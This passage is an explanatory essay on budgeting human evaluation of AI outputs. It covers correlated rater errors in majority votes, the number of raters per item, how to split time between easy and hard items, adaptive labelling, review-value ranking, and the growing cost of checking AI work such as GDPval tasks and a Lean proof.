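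With more than two options, a majority vote can be right even when most individuals are wrong, as long as the wrong votes are spread out. It can fail when the wrong votes agree, as in *When majority voting fails* (2012), where 30 workers translated each of five Chinese idioms. The most popular translation was wrong for all five, probably because most workers translated word by word. For example, 70% translated an idiom that means trying something beyond one's ability and failing as "Like a dog fails to draw a tiger". AI models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

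### Four raters voting

Bowman and colleagues pooled the answers of the four raters on each task in their sandwiching experiment. For each option, they multiplied the probabilities that the raters gave it, and they chose the option with the highest product, so a rater who was purely guessing had no influence.

For comparison, the third column below gives the score a simple vote would get if every rater had the average accuracy on every question, made mistakes independently, and chose each of the three wrong options equally often.

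| Task | Average individual | Vote if errors were independent | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, alone | 57.2% | 74% | 66.0% |
| QuALITY, five minutes, alone | 48.6% | 62% | 50.0% |
| MMLU, with assistant | 75.4% | 92% | 78.0% |
| QuALITY, five minutes, with assistant | 76.8% | 93% | 86.0% |

Voting gave about half of the possible gain in the first and last rows, and very little in the other two.

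The unaided raters on QuALITY were likely to make the same mistakes, because the question writers had tried to write questions that hurried readers would get wrong. If the raters all started at the beginning of the story, they also read the same quarter of it. On MMLU, one rater might know some law and another some biology. The MMLU raters' stated confidence was also closer to their accuracy, which helped the weighted vote favour whoever knew the answer.

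With the assistant, the pattern reversed. QuALITY raters could check its claims against the story, so one rater's failed search didn't cause another's to fail. MMLU raters had nothing to check the claims against, so if the model had a fact wrong, all four could receive the same wrong fact.

The pooled confidence did not expose these errors. The group was as certain as the scale allowed on 84 of the assisted MMLU questions, but got 19% of them wrong, which accounts for about 16 of its 22 mistakes. On QuALITY, the group was equally certain on about 11 of its 14 mistakes.

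These explanations are guesses made after the fact, based on four raters and 100 questions per condition. The 1.4-point gain on unaided QuALITY amounts to only one or two questions, and each vote score has a margin of error of roughly seven to ten points. The assisted and unaided conditions also used different questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

### One long look or several short ones

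In the accumulation model, a rater who is 70% accurate after ten minutes reaches 82% after thirty. Three raters with ten minutes each reach 78.4% by voting. Together they collect as much evidence as the single rater, but voting loses some of it because a rater who barely leans one way counts as much as one who is nearly sure.

The difference is larger for long texts. In the simple reading model, where one passage of a 20-minute story holds the answer, a rater with five minutes is right 62.5% of the time. Three raters who each read a random quarter of the story reach 68% by majority vote, because two who guess wrong can outvote one who found the passage. If the guessers deferred to whoever had found it, the group would reach 79%. One rater with all 15 minutes would reach 87.5%, because that person would read three quarters of the story without repeating any of it.

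The QuALITY results fit this. In Bowman and colleagues' study, four unaided raters had up to 20 minutes in total for each question, and their vote scored 50%. In the original QuALITY study, single annotators with no time limit scored 91.2%. The two studies used different people and questions, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points.

More time is less useful when a rater's mistake is a stable habit. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), 113 people judged each of 80 pairs of photographs three times, deciding whether both photographs showed the same person. Averaging one person's three answers was more accurate than using a single answer, so some errors were temporary. Averaging the answers of three different people improved accuracy more. In a second experiment, spreading the three rounds over three weeks brought no extra benefit.

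Time, expertise and number of raters all vary in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020). The researchers showed 48 pairs of prints to 36 professional examiners and 36 novices. Half the pairs came from the same finger, and the rest were very similar prints from different fingers. Participants had 20 seconds per pair, except for four pairs with no time limit. A false acceptance is a judgment that prints from different fingers came from the same finger.

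| Who judged | Same finger, judged the same | Different fingers, judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| One novice, 20 seconds | 71% | 50% |
| One novice, no limit | 76% | 60% |
| Three novices, no limit | 79% | 79% |
| One expert, 20 seconds | 71% | 8.5% |
| One expert, no limit | 85% | 2.8% |
| Three experts, no limit | 96% | 0% |

More time improved the experts' judgments and more raters improved them further, but neither helped the novices. With no time limit, the majority verdict of three novices was "the same" for 79% of matching pairs and 79% of differing pairs, so it did not help tell them apart. The sample is small, because only three novices and three experts judged each pair without a limit, and each group percentage covers just 24 pairs. If the novices' errors had been independent, their majority would have wrongly accepted about 65% of the differing pairs, and the difference from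 79% could be chance.

If raters lean toward acceptance but can still tell good outputs from bad to some degree, a stricter voting rule helps. Suppose each rater accepts 85% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. A majority of nine accepts 99% of the correct outputs and 73% of the wrong ones. Requiring seven approvals out of nine cuts false acceptances to 23% but also rejects 14% of the correct outputs. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* shows more generally that, with such a lean, majority votes in large groups become always right in one state of the world and always wrong in the other, and that a different threshold can correct this. Changing the threshold does not help when a particular wrong output fools nearly every rater.

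### How many raters does an item need?

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied this question, mostly for items where people legitimately disagree. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and reliable results often need more than ten.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted a simulator to real ratings, including judgments of whether comments were toxic and whether chatbot conversations were safe. The simulator produced one model whose responses matched people's and a second, worse one. For budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, the researchers looked for the split between items and raters that most reliably showed which model was better.

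The best number of raters per item depended on the metric. One or two were usually best for measuring accuracy against the majority label, but comparing the whole spread of human responses with the model's took far more. For the safety conversations, accuracy required 1,000 ratings, with one rater per conversation. Total variation, which measures the distance between two distributions of responses, required only 500, with 80 raters per conversation.

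Those 500 ratings cover six conversations. That was enough to tell two simulated models apart, but a real model might fail on a kind of conversation not among the six. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of model error or test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

Their simulator also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for each rater judging many items. For the toxicity comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20, this raised the total number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A rater's personal bias affects the whole batch, so 20 ratings from one person provide less information than 20 from different people.

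An earlier paper by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many metrics. It states the assumption behind this work, which is that the annotations are subjective, so the truth about an item is a distribution of answers. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, the researchers want to know that split, and more raters let them measure it more precisely.

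A program with a bug is different. If 60% of raters pass it, they are wrong, and a hundred more raters would only measure more precisely how convincing the program is. The advice to use more than ten raters therefore doesn't carry over to items with one right answer that most people miss. (For ranking systems on a fixed budget, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per item gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many items.)

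### What agreement can and cannot reveal

The rate at which two raters disagree gives a minimum for their error rate, because when they disagree on an accept-or-reject item, exactly one of them is wrong. The scientists who judged criticisms of research papers disagreed about correctness on 14% of the criticisms they both rated, so at least 7% of those verdicts were wrong.

How often raters agree does not show the maximum accuracy that adding raters can reach. Two independent raters who are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and so do two who are each 10% accurate. In the earlier set, where half the items are easy and half are hard, raters who are 40% accurate on the hard items agree on 52% of them, as do raters who are 60% accurate. Adding raters moves accuracy on the whole set toward 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. If half of the hard outputs are correct,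 no statistic computed from the votes alone, including kappa, can distinguish the two cases.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reports agreement (kappa) from 0.09 to 0.94 across public datasets. It treats agreement as only a rough guide to how misleading human labels are, because nobody can observe how labels relate to the truth in real data.

Unanimous agreement can also be misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were right on 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right on more than 99%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than a split vote. Suppose three raters each independently accept 80% of correct outputs, but all three accept the same 40%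 of wrong outputs and reject the rest. Every output approved by two votes to one is then correct, but if half of all outputs are wrong, only 56% of the unanimously approved ones are correct.

Some projects save money by collecting votes only until one answer leads by a set margin. With a margin of three and independent raters who are 75% accurate, the result is right 96% of the time. On an item where raters are only 40% accurate, the same rule gives the wrong answer 77% of the time. In simulations for *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021), voting stopped sooner than the theory predicted when votes were correlated, so a project may spend least on the items where its raters share a mistake.

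To find errors that raters share, a project needs verdicts from people who aren't affected by what caused the errors. Unhurried readers can check hurried ones, and specialists can check non-specialists. The check should also include items on which all the raters agreed. If a specialist rechecks 100 randomly chosen items from that group and finds no mistakes, the group's true error rate is probably below 3%.

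## Dividing an evaluation budget between easy and hard items

Suppose a project has 100 outputs to rate and 100 minutes of rater time, and 20 of the outputs are much harder to check than the rest. It could spend a minute on each, or take time from the easy outputs and give it to the hard ones. Moving time seems sensible, but how much it helps depends on what the project will use the ratings for.

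### The argument for giving hard items more time

The argument has four steps:

1. Harder items need more time.
2. Projects set one time limit for every item, however hard it is.
3. Errors therefore gather on the hard items.
4. So the time for an item should grow with its difficulty.

In the accumulation model, harder items need more time, since an item that yields evidence half as fast takes four times as long. Venanzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which difficult crowdsourcing tasks usually took longer, and they suggest using duration as a rough measure of difficulty. But this applies only to difficulty that time can overcome. A rater who knows no Finnish gains nothing from a second hour with a Finnish sentence, and a misleading argument may seem better on a second reading. Some items, such as a seating plan that works, are hard to produce but quick to check.

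Uniform limits are common. Pang and colleagues gave hurried readers 45 seconds for every QuALITY question, and the law students who reviewed court files had ten minutes for every case. But raters can still divide their time unevenly under a uniform limit. In Rahbariasl's experiment, people with a 60-second limit used an average of 17 seconds, so they could have spent three times as long on a difficult document and stayed within the limit. A limit does harm only on the items where raters run out of time. Longer limits also have a drawback on crowdsourcing sites, because a worker can accept a task and leave it untouched while nobody else can do it.

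If raters run out of time, their error rate will be higher on hard items, but most of their errors may still be on easy items if those are far more common. In the example below, one item in five is hard, and hard items account for slightly less than half of the errors.

An extra minute of rating time should go where it prevents the most harm, which may not be where errors are most frequent. If raters can only guess on an item, they are wrong half the time, and an extra minute prevents none of those errors.

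### One hundred items and 6,000 seconds

The accumulation model puts a rater's accuracy after *t* seconds at Φ(*v*√*t* / *s*). Suppose that 80 of the 100 items are easy, with *v*/*s* = 0.2, and 20 are hard, with *v*/*s* = 0.1. With equal time, each item gets 60 seconds:

easy items: Φ(0.2 × √60) = Φ(1.55) = 93.9%

hard items: Φ(0.1 × √60) = Φ(0.77) = 78.1%

and the average is 90.8%.

To make raters equally accurate on both kinds, the project has to spend four times as long on each hard item. If an easy item gets *x* seconds, then 80*x* + 20 × 4*x* = 6,000, so *x* is 37.5. Accuracy is then 89.0% on both kinds, which is lower than the previous average. The table also includes the split with the highest possible average.

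| Aim | Seconds, easy | Seconds, hard | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Average | Errors, easy + hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 60 | 60 | 93.9% | 78.1% | 90.8% | 4.9 + 4.4 |
| Highest average | 57 | 70 | 93.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% | 5.2 + 4.0 |
| Equal accuracy | 37.5 | 150 | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 8.8 + 2.2 |

Compared with equal time, the equal-accuracy split prevents about two errors on hard items and causes four on easy ones. The split that maximizes average accuracy is so close to equal time that it raises it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

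That near-tie depends on the size of the budget. One more second on an item raises accuracy by

(*v*/*s*) φ(*v*√*t*/*s*) / (2√*t*),

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The average is highest when this gain is the same for easy and hard items. For these two kinds of item, that happens at equal times when the budget allows 46 seconds per item. With less than that, the easy items should get more time than the hard ones:

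| Average seconds per item | Best time, easy | Best time, hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 60 | 57 | 70 |
| 300 | 218 | 628 |

With a budget of ten seconds per item, raters are close to guessing on hard items however the project divides the time, but a few more seconds on an easy item still help a lot. With five minutes per item, raters judge nearly all the easy items correctly, and the remaining errors are mostly on hard ones. If the aim is average accuracy, the advice to give hard items more time therefore suits a generous budget but not a tight one.

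Average rater accuracy is often the wrong aim. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model does worse on hard questions, and it gets 80% right on both easy and hard ones. If raters spent equal time on each question, they would pass 76% of answers to easy questions and 67% of answers to hard ones, because their mistakes pull both figures toward 50%, and the second one further. The developer would see a nine-point gap in performance that doesn't exist. If raters were equally accurate on both kinds, both figures would be about 73%, which is too low but allows a fair comparison.

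Some errors may also matter more to a project than others. If a mistake on a hard item does four times as much harm as one on an easy item, equal time results in 4.9 + 4 × 4.4, or about 22 units of harm, and the equal-accuracy split results in about 18. No other fixed split does better. More generally, dividing time in proportion to the time each item needs is the best fixed split when the harm from a mistake is also proportional to that time. Harm doesn't always rise with difficulty, though, since a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is easy to spot but very harmful if missed.

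### Items that more time will not settle

Now suppose that ten of the 20 hard items are so specialised that ordinary raters have an evidence rate of zero on them. With 60 seconds on every item, average accuracy falls to 88.0%. Giving all 20 hard items four times as long as the easy ones would lower it further, to 85.1%, because a quarter of the budget would go to items where raters could only guess.

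The project could instead guess on those ten items and share their ten minutes among the other 90, which raises the average to 88.8%. Or it could pay an expert from the same budget to rate the specialised items. If the expert finds them as easy as ordinary raters find the easy ones, spends 60 seconds on each, and costs three times as much per second, the average reaches 90.0%.

If no expert is available, the project can leave the items unrated. This is also the best choice where the evidence rate is negative, since raters would then be more accurate if they guessed without reading. When the ratings are used to score a model, leaving items out limits the score to what ordinary raters can judge, so anyone who publishes it should say how many items they left out and in which subjects. For training, a missing label probably does less harm than one that rewards a convincing mistake.

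These items are difficult to identify. A small pilot with two time limits can help if the project has gold labels for the pilot items.

### Spending more where doubt remains

Any fixed split needs someone to sort the items by difficulty first. In an adaptive method, raters spend a little time on every item, then more time only on those whose answers are still in doubt.

The simplest version lets each rater stop when they feel sure enough. With the stopping formulas given earlier for hasty and careful raters, the threshold that uses up 6,000 seconds on the original 100 items gives these results:

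| Items | Average seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy | 53 | 98.7% |
| 20 hard | 87 | 89.9% |
| All 100 | 60 | 97.0% |

Errors fall from about nine to three with the same total time, a far bigger gain than any fixed split could offer. The gain comes from moving on early whenever the evidence arrives quickly, on hard items as well as easy ones.

Real raters would gain less, because the calculation assumes they know exactly how strong their evidence is. When Parrish and colleagues paid raters more to abstain if they were unsure, the raters gave up many correct answers to avoid a few wrong ones. The rule also needs a maximum time, because raters would otherwise spend longest on the items where they can only guess.

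Crowdsourcing researchers have studied the same idea with extra raters instead of extra minutes. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) took 12 datasets with known labels and simulated raters who were right 60% of the time. Each item started with three labels. The researchers then added labels two at a time and trained a classifier on the resulting data.

Buying more labels for the items with the most mixed labels did worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of labels, because how mixed the labels are is a poor measure of doubt. If 600 raters say yes and 400 say no, the answer is almost certainly yes, even though the labels are very mixed. If three raters all say yes, there is still a 23% chance that the answer is no with raters this poor. The extra labels kept going to a small group of mixed items, and items with unanimous but wrong labels never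 got more.

Sheng and colleagues then estimated the chance that the majority is wrong. If they know nothing about the raters' accuracy in advance, the share of raters who would say yes follows a Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1) distribution after *a* yes votes and *b* no votes. The chance that a yes majority is wrong is the probability that this share is below one half. It is 6% for three votes to none, 31% for two to one, and practically zero for 600 to 400.

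The trained classifier averaged 73.7% accuracy when labels were spread evenly across items. Accuracy rose to 76.4% when labels went to items whose votes were inconclusive, to 78.8% when they went to items where the classifier's predictions were uncertain, and to 79.5% when the two signals were combined. The classifier's uncertainty probably helps because it reflects similar items as well as the few votes on the item itself.

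Every item in these simulations was equally hard, so the gain came entirely from finding items with unlucky early labels. The simulated raters also made independent mistakes. Sheng and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations and expect real raters' errors to be correlated.

### How the cost grows with difficulty

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, added items of different difficulty. In their model, *q* is the chance that a perfectly reliable rater sees an item as a "yes". An item with *q* near 0 or 1 is clear, and one with *q* near one half is confusing. They measure this with

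*λ* = (2*q* − 1)²,

which is 0.64 when 90% of perfect raters would agree on the answer and 0.04 when only 60% would. A similar quantity, *σ*², describes how reliable the pool of raters is.

They proved that, to bring the average error on *m* items below *ε*, the number of ratings has to grow as

adaptive: (*m* / (*λ*_avg *σ*²)) log(1/*ε*)

fixed in advance: (*m* / (*λ*_min *σ*²)) log(1/*ε*).

Here 1/*λ*_avg is the average of 1/*λ* over all items, and *λ*_min is the value of *λ* for the hardest item. Evaluators who fix the number of ratings per item in advance can't tell which items are hard, so they have to collect as many ratings for every item as the hardest one needs.

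Suppose that 80% of the items have *λ* = 0.64 and 20% have *λ* = 0.04. Then 1/*λ* is about 1.6 for the easy items and 25 for the hard ones, with an average of 6.25. The fixed scheme needs 25 / 6.25, or four times, as many ratings as the adaptive one. The adaptive scheme gives a hard item 16 times as many ratings as an easy one, so a fifth of the items take up 80% of the budget. (These ratios are approximate, since the proof leaves out constant factors.)

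The budget needed has the same form as in the accumulation model, where the time needed grows as 1/*v*². Hard items get a much larger share here than in the 6,000-second example, partly because they differ more from the easy ones and partly because the formulas describe budgets large enough to make errors rare. Hard items should get the most extra time at such budgets, as the earlier table of budgets showed.

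Khetan and Oh's method works in rounds. The project first buys a few ratings for every item and gives each item a confidence score. It permanently labels the items with clear scores, then buys more ratings per item for the rest. To set the thresholds for a clear score, the project has to know roughly how difficulty varies across its items and how reliable its raters are.

The method also cannot detect errors that most raters share, because Khetan and Oh define the true answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. This limitation matters a great deal for AI outputs. If a faulty program would fool 90% of raters, the method treats it as an easy item and passes it in an early round. A project that uses such a method therefore still has to pay specialists to recheck some items that look settled.

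### The risk of an error and the value of a review

An adaptive method can be good at finding doubtful items and still spend time badly, if nobody can resolve the doubt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, make this point about AI answers that people check before users see them. They propose ranking answers by

review value = risk × ease of repair × impact / cost,

where risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong.

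The order can be the reverse of a ranking by risk. Suppose that three items matter equally:

| Item | Risk of an error | Chance that a review fixes it | Minutes | Errors fixed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket receipt | 10% | 90% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Seating problem | 30% | 50% | 20 | 0.45 |
| Finnish sentence, no Finnish speaker | 50% | 0% | any | 0 |

A reviewer should start with the receipt, although it is the least likely to contain a mistake.

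Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them correct and half containing errors the researchers had inserted. When the budget covered reviewing 144 answers (20%), even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so the two were almost equally good at picking out wrong answers.

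The two rankings picked different wrong answers. Ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that a reviewer could correct directly from the source, such as a wrong number, while ranking by review value selected about 102. After those corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 72% under the review-value ranking.

Despite the gain, the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by severity, rose from 55% to 67%. In one run that the researchers broke down by error type, ranking by review value sent nearly all the wrong numbers to review but none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. The researchers scored those overstatements as twice as serious, but the overstatements had no single obvious correction. The test gave no credit for withholding a bad answer or passing it to someone else. A project that can do either should give less weight to how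 easy an answer is to correct.

The experiment shows that the two rankings can differ, but it is weak evidence about how much a real project would gain. The researchers set the scores for ease of repair by hand, and the advantage disappeared when they raised the underlying scores by 0.2. No people reviewed the answers. Most importantly for questions of time, the main runs assumed that every answer took the same effort to review. A further check with a rough proxy for effort gave a similar advantage, but nobody measured how long a review takes.

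### What projects spend on each item

Pang and colleagues spent $9.10 on each QuALITY question, including the cost of writing it and of questions they later discarded. A reader with a time limit earned about $3.28 for ten questions, or 33 cents each, while a reader with no time limit earned about $14.63 for an article with 20 questions, or 73 cents each. The untimed answers cost a little over twice as much and were nearly twice as accurate.

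Professional work costs far more to check. For *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, experts in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, such as producing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, report averages for 220 of these tasks:

| | Time | Cost at median wages |
|---|---|---|
| An expert does the task | 404 minutes | $361 |
| An expert reviews a model's version | 109 minutes | $86 |

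Experts took 27% as long to check the work as to do it. They estimated how long the work took to do, while software recorded the review times, and only for each expert's first review of a task. Later reviews were probably faster, which may be why the paper also gives an average of just "over an hour" per comparison. Each model produced three versions of every task and three experts graded each version, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If the experts graded each comparison separately, evaluating one model took around 2,000 hours or more.

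Even with that much time, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement is about taste, since the graders also considered style and layout. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

Patwardhan and colleagues also work out when it is worth checking a model's work at all. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

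*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the chance that the result is good enough, and *H* is the time to do the task by hand. If *M* is small, this saves time only when *w* is above *R*/*H*, or 27%. The older model GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so checking its work and fixing the failures took longer than doing everything by hand. GPT-5 won 39% and made the expert about 12% faster. The formula assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake, and it leaves out the harm from a serious error that slips through.

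The tasks in some AI evaluations are getting longer. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, scores a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November update that added tasks far longer than the original ones. METR's times don't include checking the result. Checking may take seconds if a program can test the answer, but otherwise people have to judge it. For example, METR's staff scored AI systems' designs for new evaluations and found none of them useful. The article gives no time for that scoring. If checking took 27% as long as doing the task, as in *GDPval*, a 40-hour task would need about 11 hours of review.

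A computer check can remove much of this work, but what remains may be the most specialised part. In autumn 2026, five physicists reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that 1,147 pages of material were to follow the computer-readable version. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 190 hours to read them.

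The proof was also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that the hard question was whether the proof established the theorem that had been announced. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones, and they had finished by 25 November. They don't say how many hours this took or what it cost.

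Few results will be reviewed by five leading specialists. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The Lean code also needs tests to confirm what it establishes, and nobody had yet run them systematically. Three papers without Lean code had already been retracted because of a sign error. Spending ten hours reviewing each of the 722 papers would take more than 7,000 hours. The Yang–Mills committee has the same shortage of reviewing time on a smaller scale. It can't promise to review every submission, and it now releases further material from OpenAI with a label saying it is unassessed and a note of any problems the committee already knows about.

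| Item | Size or time to produce | Time to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY question | About 5,000 tokens of text | 45 seconds, or about 3 minutes with no limit | $9.10, including writing |
| *GDPval* task | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | $86 for a review |
| METR task | Varies, scored by how long people take | Not given | Not given |
| Yang–Mills proof | 1,147 pages | No hours given | Not given |

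Only *GDPval* gives both the time to do a task and the time to check it, and its averages don't show whether checking still takes 27% as long as the work when tasks are longer. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's original data, the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. If checking time stays a constant share of task time, a project that always tests models at their limit will need eight times as much checking time per item each year. The increase will be smaller if the share falls as tasks get longer, or if a computer can check more of the work.
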